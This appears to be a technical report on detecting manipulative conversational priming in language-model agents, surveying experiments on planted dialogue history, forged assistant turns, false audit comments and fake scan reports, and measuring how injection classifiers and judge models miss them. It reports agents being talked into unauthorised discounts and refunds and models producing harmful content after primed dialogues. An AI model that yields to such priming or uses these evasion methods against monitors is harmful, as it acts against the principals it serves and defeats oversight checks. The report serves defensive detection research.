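# Detecting manipulative conversational priming in language-model agents: inspecting the input or watching the behaviour

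## What conversational priming is and where it can be detected

Conversational priming is the use of earlier text in a language model's context to change how the model later answers or acts. It is of most interest in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as search, email or payments. The priming text often contains no instruction, and much of it reads like small talk, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands will often miss it.

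Suppose a shop's support agent can look up orders and pay refunds, but the shop doesn't allow refunds after thirty days. A customer chats with the agent for a while, thanks it for last week's help, and mentions in passing that someone has already agreed to an exception. Two turns later, the customer treats the exception as settled. The last message is a refund request that an honest customer could have written, and the agent pays. Nobody told the agent to ignore its rules, and the request that triggered the payment was the least suspicious message in the conversation.

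OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a support desk of this sort as its model for the wider problem. The agent acts for an employer and hears all day from outsiders who may mislead it. A milder version happened in 2025, when Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for staff in a San Francisco office. Staff talked it into numerous discount codes over Slack, and other customers then used those discounts to get their own quoted prices cut. Newer models ran the shop better but still gave in to persuasion. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes how a staff member convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive. The agent then announced that a human employee was now the chief executive.

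### Why earlier text reaches later steps

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which consists of instructions, conversation, documents, tool results and stored memory, and then writes either a reply or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the context, which the model then reads again in full. A remark in a customer's third message is therefore still part of the input when the agent handles a refund request in the ninth.

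Markers in the context show which passages came from the shop and which from the customer. Developers train models to trust the two differently, but this training only creates a tendency, which no mechanism enforces. If a customer writes that the shop agreed to an exception, the model has to work out from the text whether it did, unless it has a tool to check. Stored memory can prolong the problem for days. Anthropic's shopkeeper kept notes because the full history would have overflowed its context window, and a false claim in such notes can come back long after the conversation that produced it.

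An agent needs to use earlier text to be useful. A customer who gives an order number in the second message expects the agent to know it in the fifth. Because agents rely on earlier text in this way, legitimate and manipulative context can be hard for a detector to tell apart.

### Priming and its neighbours

Prompt injection is text from a third party that gets an agent to do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the third party as someone other than the user or the AI, who puts malicious instructions into the conversation. The classic case is a command inside a web page or an email. Priming needs no command, and the person doing it may be the one the agent is talking to. The two can overlap. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack email that outside researchers reported to it. The attacker wrote the email as a follow-up to a meeting and claimed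 that the assistant already had authorisation for what came next. The attack worked in half of the tests with one user request. Its instructions made the email an injection, and the invented history around them was priming.

A multi-turn jailbreak is a conversation that leads a model step by step to content or actions it would refuse on a direct request. In conversational priming, the attacker may instead want an action the agent routinely performs, such as paying a refund. A detector that looks for forbidden content would therefore find nothing wrong with the refund in the shop example, before or after the payment.

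Ordinary persuasion is harder to separate from manipulative priming. A customer who argues that the parcel arrived broken and that thirty days is unfair is trying to change what the agent does, and is entitled to try. In this report, priming is manipulative when someone places the text to get an outcome that the agent's principals, the people or company it acts for, have not authorised. Whether a text meets that definition depends on facts outside its wording. The same sentence about an agreed exception is manipulation if the customer made it up and useful information if a supervisor agreed to it yesterday. OpenAI makes a related point about "AI firewalls", products that classify an agent's inputs as malicious or regular. It says that recognising a well-developed attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to do it.

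### Where the term comes from

In psychology, priming covers a wide range of changes in perception, judgment and behaviour after slight exposure to words, pictures or other stimuli. Many experiments have shown, for example, that people recognise "nurse" as a word faster after reading "doctor". Claims that a few words can change people's goals and conduct have replicated much less reliably. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) reports two attempts to repeat a famous finding that words about achievement make people do better at word puzzles. Neither found the effect, with 98 participants in the first analysis and 66 in the second. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications and found a significant effect in the original direction in 12 of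 the 18 whose teams included an author of the original study, but in none of the 52 by independent teams.

Language-model researchers borrowed the term from this literature as an analogy. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) use "contextual priming" to describe how an earlier reply in a dialogue can steer a model towards content it should refuse. They introduce the idea with the example of shoppers who buy French wine when French music is playing, which is behavioural priming, the kind with shakier evidence. They also cite an earlier use of the word, in a 2023 paper by Vega and colleagues on "priming attacks". The phrase "conversational priming" comes from the title of *ContextualJailbreak*, by Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (May 2026). Because the name is only an analogy, evidence for priming in language models has to come from experiments on language models.

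In those experiments, Miao and colleagues placed an invented, mildly harmful earlier reply in the dialogue and asked eight chat models to continue from it. With one such dialogue per request, a judging model gave the answer the top harm score in 78.8% of cases on average, compared with 48.5% when the models saw only the reworded opening question. The gap overstates the effect of the planted reply alone, because the comparison also dropped the final request. A more useful comparison for detection replaced the planted reply with a bare expression of agreement. This lowered the rate to 40.5%, so the content of the earlier text mattered far more than a show of consent. Two content filters, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service, reduced the attack's success only to a limited extent. A filter that looks for unnatural text was largely ineffective because the planted text is fluent.

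Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used an automated search to generate whole dialogues and tested them on four open models with 50 harmful requests. They counted an answer as a success if a judge model scored it 4 or 5 for harm on a scale from 0 to 5.

| What the model received | Mean success, four open models |
|---|---|
| The final request alone | 37.5% |
| The same content as one long message | 73.5% |
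| The same content as an earlier dialogue | 97.5% |

They concluded that the dialogue form itself strengthens the effect, and attributed this to the model's training to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Miao and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found little difference, with 78.7% as a dialogue and about 75% as a single message. The results may differ partly because the later study's search kept the dialogues that worked in dialogue form, which puts any single-message version at a disadvantage. For someone building a detector, it is safer to assume that much of the effect comes from the content, and that priming text may be in one message or spread across ten.

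In both experiments, chat models wrote text and another model judged how harmful it was. Neither experiment had an agent calling tools, so the evidence that priming changes actions has to come from other work.

### Where the evidence can appear

Input-level analysis examines the text of a conversation before the agent acts on it. In the refund case, a detector can read the claim that someone granted an exception and perhaps compare it with the shop's records. A detector that scores each message alone may well pass every one of them, but a stateful detector, which carries a record from turn to turn, can at least register that the exception was first mentioned without support and later treated as fact.

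As the model reads, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called internal activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that works on these numbers instead of the words, so only people with access to the model's internals can use one. The agent then acts, and its trace (the log of its steps, tool calls and results) will show a refund on a fifty-day-old order, possibly without the usual lookup beforehand. Behavioural monitoring uses such records and the agent's outputs. OpenAI's Safe Url, a narrow example, checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either asks the user or blocks the transmission. This check doesn't require identifying what persuaded the agent.

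The operator can also produce new evidence with a counterfactual re-run, running the agent again from the same point without the friendly turns to see whether it still pays. This requires at least one extra run for every case.

### Presence and effect

A detector may test whether the context contains manipulative text or whether the context has changed what the agent does. Either can be true without the other.

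| | The agent's behaviour changes | The agent's behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative text is present** | The customer invents an exception and the agent pays | The customer invents an exception; the agent checks the records and declines |
| **No manipulative text is present** | A supervisor records a real exception and the agent pays | A customer asks for a refund on day ten and the agent pays as usual |

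Many cases fall in the top right cell. Most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 dialogues that had received the top harm score on one open model and replayed them unaltered on closed models. The dialogues succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus refused outright in 26 of the 40 cases and Sonnet in 25. A detector that reads only the text would give each dialogue the same verdict whichever model received it.

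Examples for the bottom left cell are just as easy to find. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) treats reading and research, where nobody is trying to persuade the model, as a separate source of shifts in its answers and tool choices. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, merely replacing the verb "write" with "discuss" can switch a model from calling a tool to answering in text.

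*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* also makes the second question precise. For a request *x*, an action *a* and accumulated context *c*, it compares *p*(*a* | *x*, ∅), the probability of the action without accumulated context, with *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*), the probability with it. Because these are probabilities, a single pair of runs can mislead. An agent that pays late refunds one time in five, whatever the conversation, will sometimes pay in one run and decline in the next.

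Reading the text can at best establish whether priming is present. Re-runs provide evidence about whether it affected the agent. A trace shows what the agent did but not why. A probe can help detect either the presence of priming or its effect, depending on how its training examples were labelled.

### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each session a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a score raises an alert. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 support sessions contain manipulation, so the base rate, the share of all sessions that are manipulated, is 1%. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 90 of those 100 sessions, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Staff receive 585 alerts, of which 90 are correct, so precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 15%.

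Precision depends heavily on the base rate. A researcher might well build a test set in which half the sessions are manipulated. On that set, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of about 95%, but its precision falls below 2% if only one session in a thousand is manipulated. Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more manipulated sessions. If the detector now flags 60 of the 100 manipulated sessions and 0.5% of the legitimate ones (about 50), more than half of its alerts are correct, but it misses 40 manipulated sessions instead of 10.

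The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a random manipulated case above a random legitimate one, so it does not depend on a chosen threshold. Chance is 0.5. If two manipulated sessions score 0.9 and 0.5 and two legitimate ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the manipulated session scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC does not reflect the base rate. It also averages over thresholds that no operator would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of manipulated sessions at a false-positive rate of 1%, which may be the highest rate the staff can handle.

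All of these measures depend on which sessions count as manipulated. For the 40 dialogues on Claude Opus 4.7, a perfect detector of manipulative text would flag all 40. A perfect detector of effect would flag the 7 that succeeded, or up to 14 if partial answers count, assuming that priming caused every one of them. Scored against labels for the presence of manipulative text, the effect detector would have a true-positive rate of 17.5% to 35%, even though it made no mistakes about whether priming had an effect.

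## Measuring how context changes an agent

Building a detector for the effect of priming first requires measuring that effect in an experiment that controls what the agent reads. The basic method is to give a model the same request with and without some earlier text and count how often its answer or action changes. The unprimed case is hard to define. It could be an agent that has read nothing, one that has discussed a cookie recipe or one that has read a true statement, and these agents behave differently.

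### Asking the same question twice

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* compares what a model says, as well as what it does, before and after context accumulates. For an answer *y* to a question *x*, a belief shift is a change from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), in the same notation as for actions. "Belief" here refers only to these observable responses, not to what happens inside the model.

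The researchers first ask the model to choose between two opposing statements or to rate its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure behaviour, they ask which action it would take or give it made-up tools that each imply a position, and a second model judges which side the choice favours. The model then fills its context by debating another model, going through ten rounds of persuasion, reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researching a topic on the web. Finally, the researchers repeat the original question. Debate and persuasion used 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas, while reading and research used 51 political survey questions.

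The table gives the percentage of responses that changed.

| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Persuasion: answers | Persuasion: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
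| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

(The paper's prose swaps the labels "open-source" and "closed-source" for some of these models. Its table has them right.)

GPT-5 changed its stated answers more often than its actions, while Claude did the reverse, so an agent's stated opinion is a poor guide to what it will do. When the researchers varied the persuasion from two rounds to ten, stated answers shifted mostly in the early rounds, but changes in actions kept accumulating. A test that stops after two rounds would probably underestimate the effect on tool use.

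These percentages do not estimate how often manipulation succeeds. The persuasion columns cover only one technique, supplying relevant information, and a model may be right to change its answer when it learns something relevant. For GPT-5, this technique also changed the largest share of stated answers, while the other four changed between 60.8% and 65.7%. The researchers also chose safety questions on which one model complied and another refused, which leaves more room for answers to change than ordinary questions would.

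A more serious limitation is that the experiment compares a full context with an empty one and has no neutral conversation of similar length. Some of the changes may come from any ten-round conversation, or from asking twice. GPT-5's action figures give some reason to suspect this, because they stayed between 40.0% and 43.9% in debate and under all five techniques, which makes it hard to attribute the change to the persuasive content. Technique also had no detectable effect on actions in a statistical test across GPT-5 and Claude (p = 0.98).

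The evidence on stated answers is stronger. After debate, GPT-5's ratings moved by an average of 29 points out of 100, which is a lot for random variation. Reading also tended to shift answers towards the politics of the text, which repeated questioning alone would not do.

The researchers then tried to find out which sentences were responsible. Reading three conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers to ten survey questions. The figure was still 90% after they replaced the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question with a placeholder. They interpret this as an effect of the texts' broader framing. A simpler possibility is that plenty of argument remained, since texts of that length can hold thousands of sentences.

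### How often answers change without persuasion

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) show how much a before-and-after count can include by default. They asked three small models which of two opposing claims they agreed with, on questions with no objectively correct answer. They then showed each model an argument for the other side and asked again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked a third time.

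In a baseline that used no persuasion tactic, gpt-4.1-nano still switched sides and stayed there in 51.5% of trials. The five tactics raised this to between 63.3% and 69.4%, so most of what looks like successful persuasion happened without them. Llama 3.1 8B switched and stayed in 86.7% of baseline trials, and every tactic lowered that rate, to between 66% and 81%. Without the baseline, an experimenter would have reported those lower rates as successful persuasion. Larger models may well be steadier, but an experimenter needs to run the baseline to find out.

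One way to reduce the noise is to stop relying on single answers. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to seven answer options. If *p*ₖ is the probability of option *k*, the stance score is

*b* = Σ *p*ₖ (*k* − 1) / 6,

which runs from 0 to 1. A model that gives options 4 and 5 equal probability scores about 0.58, whereas its sampled answers would flip between the two and look like changes of mind.

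The researchers measured each model's score with no conversation, then placed agents in a simulated social network and measured their scores again after each of ten rounds. With one persuader in the network, average scores generally moved away from the no-context preference and towards the persuader. With two opposed persuaders, average scores ended much closer to that preference. The second persuader also added text, so the volume of text alone is unlikely to explain the one-sided movement. Agents rarely wrote that their stance had changed when their scores showed that it had, so a monitor that relies on agents reporting such changes would often miss them.

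This measurement requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The agents had no external tools and the researchers assigned their starting stances, so the experiment is better evidence about how to measure a stance than about how a deployed agent would act.

### When the neutral conversation isn't neutral

In their main experiment, Jeong and colleagues give the agent tools and test for a subtler effect. Suppose someone talks an agent into opposing climate geoengineering, and its next task is to research ways to quit smoking. The researchers call any effect of the persuasion on this unrelated task "persuasion propagation".

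The experiment compared three conditions. In C0, the agent started the task with no added text. In C1, it first had a neutral exchange. In C2, it first read one persuasive sentence of at most 28 words against its stated position. In both C1 and C2, three follow-up requests asked it to commit to what it had just read. The persuasive sentences had almost no overlap in meaning with the tasks, so a filter that looks for task-relevant text would have had little to detect. The agent then either wrote and debugged Python code or researched a topic on the web, with five tasks of each kind. The main runs used gpt-4.1-nano. Web research had 150 runs each of C0 and C1, and 750 of C2.

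| Web research, average per run | No added text (C0) | Neutral text (C1) | Persuasive text (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Searches | 2.51 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| Different pages visited | 4.62 | 4.22 | 5.24 |
| Different domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

The paper's headline result is that persuasion increased execution time by 56% and the number of domains visited by 16.3% "relative to a baseline", which is the neutral text. Compared with no added text, persuasion increased execution time by only about 15% and slightly reduced the number of domains. The agent took 34 seconds longer with persuasive text than with neutral text, about 22 of them because the neutral text made it faster and about 13 because the persuasive text made it slower. The whole increase in domains arises because the agent visited fewer after the neutral text than with no added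 text.

The coding results follow the same pattern. Coding took 21 seconds with no added text, 51 after the neutral exchange and 25 after persuasion. Persuasion therefore appears to halve the coding time compared with the neutral exchange, but to lengthen it slightly compared with no added text. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive runs mostly look more like those with no added text than like the neutral ones.

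The neutral comparison still makes sense because a claim about persuasion is a claim about content, so the control should have the same number of turns and the same requests to commit. But this works only if the neutral text has no particular effect of its own. In the paper's example, the neutral exchange is about a recipe for chocolate chip cookies in six bullet points. Perhaps a request for something short and tidy makes the agent work faster on the next task too. That would fit the web research results but not the coding results, where the neutral exchange more than doubled the time. Using several unrelated neutral conversations would show whether the effect comes from one of them or from having a conversation at all.

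After this correction, agents in the persuasive condition still took longer (p = 0.013), ran more searches (p = 0.035) and visited more pages (p = 0.018) than agents given no added text. But these were three of seven measures, and none of the three results would pass a strict correction for seven tests. Runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 71 seconds for execution time after persuasion, so we can infer very little from the duration of one session.

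It is also doubtful that the remaining effect should be called persuasion. Agents that had changed their stance averaged 94.8 seconds and 3.19 searches, while those that had not averaged 97.9 seconds and 3.02 searches. If adopting the new opinion caused the change in behaviour, the two groups should differ more than that. For each combination of persona and persuasion tactic, the researchers also compared how often the agent changed its stance with how much its later behaviour changed, and found no reliable relationship on any measure.

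A separate test skipped the persuasion and stated the belief directly before the task. One group of agents read that they believed a claim and a second that they disbelieved it, and both were told to act accordingly. A third group was told to stay neutral. Each group had 250 runs. Agents averaged 3.18 searches when told they believed the claim, 4.42 when told they disbelieved it and 4.35 when told to stay neutral. The belief group also visited fewer pages than the disbelief group, but the number of domains did not differ reliably.

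A stated belief can change how an agent does an unrelated task. However, this text tells the agent how to act, so it is closer to an ordinary instruction than to priming. It also had the opposite effect to the persuasive sentence, reducing searching rather than increasing it.

In this test, the agent ran 4.35 searches after a neutral preface that told it to proceed normally, compared with 2.51 with no preface. This increase of about 73% was far larger than the increase after persuasion, even though the neutral preface contained no persuasion.

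### Planted claims that changed few verdicts

Some priming text fails to change an agent's behaviour, and a null result is informative if the experiment could have found an effect. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested a claim much like the customer's invented exception. He wrote 100 short pieces of code, each with one known security flaw, and asked eight models to review them. He then left the code unchanged but added comments claiming, among other things, that a security team had already audited it.

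| Model | Flaws found, bare code | Flaws found, planted comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
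| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The last two columns matter most. If the comments do nothing, each model should newly miss about as many flaws as it newly finds. Thornton's statistical test (McNemar's exact test) checks for an imbalance between the two. It found no significant imbalance for any model, with every p-value above 0.21. Across all eight models, the comments coincided with 48 new misses and 53 new finds.

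Those columns also show the danger of counting changes without regard to direction. DeepSeek-Coder changed its result on 29 of 100 samples, a higher percentage than gpt-oss-120b after a debate, yet the comments did not push it reliably either way. Looking only at the flaws a model had found in the bare code would be just as misleading. With the comments added, Llama missed 12 of the 72 flaws it had found before but found 11 others, so the losses alone would suggest a 17% success rate for the attacker.

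Thornton also found a faulty comparison in his own data. He tried three more elaborate kinds of comment on the first 30 samples, and detection appeared to improve by 2 to 11 percentage points because he was comparing those results with the bare-code results for all 100. The first 30 contained no Java, the hardest of the three languages for the reviewers, and the commercial models already found 98% of the flaws in them without any comments. When he compared results with and without comments on the same samples, the effect was close to zero.

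Thornton calculates that the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop of 10 percentage points. This assumes that comments cause new misses and no new finds, which fits the strong commercial models better than the open ones, whose results changed in both directions. Even for the strong models, the experiment could have missed a drop of 5 points, because five new misses and no new finds would give p = 0.063. Thornton also ran each case only once, used fixed comments that no attacker had refined against a particular model, and did not measure false alarms.

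Other experiments on code review do find effects. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and varied the information around it, such as who wrote it or what an earlier scan had concluded. All eight models they tested changed verdicts. The average gap between a reassuring context and an alarming one was 23.5% for the earlier scan result and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These gaps combine the effects of both contexts, so they will tend to be larger than the gap between either context and the code alone.

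The context mostly changed how willing the models were to call code vulnerable. When an alarming context made a model catch more real flaws, it also increased false alarms by a nearly equal amount. This resembles moving a detector's threshold without improving the detector. An attacker can still exploit this shift. Shahriar and colleagues used forged information about a code change and an invented scan report to make the reviewer miss up to 97% of the flaws it had previously detected. That figure counts only flaws detected at first, so it has the same problem as the Llama example, but random changes of verdict could not plausibly explain all of it.

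*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports the best-controlled comparison. Models received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, while the control notes were true and covered the same operations in the same function, so the two conditions differed mainly in whether the notes were true. False reassurance reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms, which stated that a check was missing when it was present, never significantly reduced accuracy, partly because the models looked for the check and found it.

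The disagreement with Thornton may come partly from the difficulty of the code. His samples were 15 to 60 lines long, and conventional scanning tools could find every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues found that context had 1.3 to 2 times as much influence on the detection of flaws that require reasoning as on the detection of those with an obvious pattern. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Thornton's weaker models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws in code without comments, and adding comments still had no consistent effect on them. Models may also give more weight to a report that appears to come from an analysis tool than to a remark by whoever wrote the code, although none of these experiments compares the two directly.

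### Choosing the control

Every comparison leaves a different set of explanations open, so an experimenter should choose the control before calling a change priming.

| Compare the suspect context with | What a difference may reflect |
|---|---|
| The same context, run again | Random variation between runs |
| No earlier text | Any effect of added text, including its length and format |
| Neutral text with the same number of turns | The suspect content, or a peculiarity of the neutral text |
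| Text arguing the opposite | Which side the text takes, with both pushes added together |
| A true claim about the same matter | Whether the agent distinguishes true from false |

Comparing how the shop's refund agent behaves after the invented exception and after an empty conversation would almost certainly show a difference, because the agent is supposed to take notice when a customer mentions an exception. A more useful test would replay the late refund request after several harmless chats of the same length, after a chat that mentions an exception the shop's records confirm, and after one that mentions an exception the records don't contain.

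Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent pays in 5% of runs after harmless chat, 90% after the real exception and 85% after the false one. Comparing only harmless chat with the false exception suggests that the agent is highly susceptible to priming. Including the real exception narrows down the fault, because it shows that the agent responds to exceptions as it should but hardly ever checks whether they exist. If it instead paid in 90% of runs after the real exception and 8% after the false one, the customer's claim alone would have almost no effect, and a detector that flagged every mention of an exception would mostly interrupt legitimate refunds.

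The result also applies only to the model tested. The main runs by Jeong and colleagues used a small model, and *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, all of which now have stronger successors. Thornton's test included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and neither changed significantly. But newer models are not uniformly resistant, since the dialogues that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed on closed models gave uneven results. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent should therefore repeat the comparison, with the same controls, before relying on a detector tuned to the old model.

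## Inspecting single messages and documents

An operator can catch priming earliest by checking text before the agent reads it, whether the text is a customer's message, a web page, a tool result or a stored note. A successful check stops the priming before it affects the agent. But because the agent has not yet acted, the check can use only the text and whatever the operator knows about its origin.

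A full check has four steps. Software first identifies the channel the text came through and how far the operator trusts that channel. If the text presents itself as part of an existing record, the software then checks its integrity by looking for it in that record. Next, a detector scores the content. Finally, the software passes the text, marks it as untrusted or blocks it. The source and integrity checks require no judgement about meaning, so they are worth doing even where content scoring is weak.

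### Source and integrity

An email that asks for details of a company's stock market listing may be a normal request from a colleague or an attack by an outsider. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, use this example to argue that nobody can classify an instruction from its wording alone. A trust label adds some of the missing context, but it describes the channel the message came through, not whether the message is true. A colleague can be mistaken or dishonest, and an untrusted web page may contain the fact the agent needs.

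The memory software tested in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) labels the user's turns as trusted, and tool output, web content and text from other agents as untrusted. Whoever writes to the memory can lower the label on their own text but cannot raise it above their own trust level.

Integrity matters most for conversation history. In many chat systems, the customer's program sends the whole history to the server with each request, including the model's supposed replies. An attacker who controls that program can insert a reply the model never gave, similar to those Miao and colleagues planted.

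The server can detect fabricated or altered assistant turns by logging each reply, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, when the model writes it. When the next request arrives, the server compares every assistant turn in the history with the log, in order, and flags any turn without a match. This check doesn't require judging whether a turn is persuasive. False alarms come from record-keeping problems, for example when an application shortens old replies to save space and the server does not log the shortened version.

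In the refund case, the comparison would catch a forged turn in which the agent approves the exception, but not a customer's own message claiming that the agent approved it last week. To check that claim, the software would have to find it in the message and search the log for the approval, which again means interpreting content.

An attacker can also move the forged material into an ordinary message. In experiments by Miao and colleagues and by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, priming text in a single message still usually succeeded, so comparing the log completely blocks one method of attack but not this one.

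The log also doesn't help once the agent has repeated a false claim in its own words. Karunanidhi cites Louck's (2026) argument that an attacker can make a claim appear to come from a trusted source by passing it through the agent's own summary. The log would correctly show that the agent wrote the summary. To prevent this, the software has to copy the original source's label to anything the agent writes from that source.

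### How a classifier turns text into a score

Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small classifiers from Meta, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them into two numbers, *b* for benign and *a* for attack. A standard function called softmax converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ).

A message with *b* = 3 and *a* = −2 scores about 0.007, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard test set. The threshold for the larger Prompt Guard model was 0.004, so that model would flag the same message. The score's meaning depends on the training examples and the operator's threshold, even though it looks like the probability of an attack.

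Even at that low threshold, the larger model missed 53% of the attacks in the same test set and the smaller one missed 84%. ProtectAI-v2, a classifier from another vendor, missed 55%.

Karunanidhi compared several kinds of detector, including the four-stage filter in the memory software, which Karunanidhi's own company makes. The stages check the format, look for passwords and other secrets, apply fixed rules and, for some texts, query a language model. In the table, direct injections are standalone prompts, while indirect ones arrive in content the agent fetches. The "suspicious words" column covers harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks.

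| Detector | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless text with suspicious words flagged | Ordinary text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Four-stage filter with Haiku | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

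(The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but the lower rate belongs to a version without the language model.)

The judge alone did at least as well as the full filter in every column, so the reason to add the other stages is to reduce cost. Those stages also catch less than they appear to. Without the language model, the filter still caught 62% of indirect injections, but the injection rules caught none of them. The check for secrets made all the detections, because the attacks contained text that looked like passwords.

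### An instruction inside an ordinary document

A classifier might react to dangerous subject matter, or it might detect an instruction planted where it does not belong. To distinguish these possibilities, Biswas varied the wording and position of instructions independently. Some instructions had harmful wording, while others had harmless wording but would still take over the agent's task. Each appeared both alone and inside the same set of documents. The table gives the mean attack scores.

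| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector of planted instructions should give higher scores when the instruction is inside a document, because that placement makes it an indirect injection. Scores fell in five of the six comparisons and rose in the other from 0.001 to 0.005.

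Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than structure. That fits the larger Prompt Guard model, but ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless wording more than twice the score of harmful wording when each stood alone. A follow-up test explains its behaviour better, showing that coherent text around the instruction hid it from the detector, while length had little effect. ProtectAI-v2 scored the instruction 0.007 when it was surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 when it was surrounded by the same length of meaningless padding.

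These means do not show how many attacks get through. Both 0.070 and 0.005 are above their detectors' thresholds, but a few high scores can pull up a mean. A larger test measured miss rates on 150 injections placed in emails and tables. These injections change how the agent responds, for instance by making it answer in another language. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard model each missed 69% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard model missed 97%.

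Changing the thresholds would not make the three detectors effective. ProtectAI-v2 also flagged 40% of the harmless documents, and its AUROC was 0.42, so it scored a harmless document above a manipulated one more often than not. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag only 1% of the harmless documents, each detector missed at least 96% of the attacks.

Sending uncertain cases to a person would not help much either, because the attacks that the detectors missed had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, which an operator would read as confidently safe. Many of the missed attacks also worked. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard model had let through between 53% and 68% of the injections that succeeded against two small open models.

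Qwen2.5-7B, a language model used as a judge, missed 80.5% of the 150 injections at its original threshold, but its AUROC was 0.91, so a better threshold would catch many more. A judge that follows instructions can also be manipulated by instructions in the content it inspects. When Biswas added a note to each of about 210 attacks, telling the judge that the content was safe, the judge missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught only 10 it had missed.

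All the documents came from one benchmark, and the instruction was always at the end. Biswas says the detectors' 512-token limit did not cut it off, because the inputs had a median length of 19 tokens. But that is about one sentence, which sounds more like the instruction alone than an email with an instruction attached, so the detector may never have processed some of the instructions it missed. The padding test avoids this problem because 600 characters fit well within the limit.

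### Known-answer detection

Another approach exploits language models' tendency to follow stray instructions. The defender gives a separate detection model an instruction with a known answer, such as repeating a random string and ignoring whatever follows, and then appends the suspect text. If the string is missing from the output, something in the text has probably overridden the instruction, so the defender flags the text.

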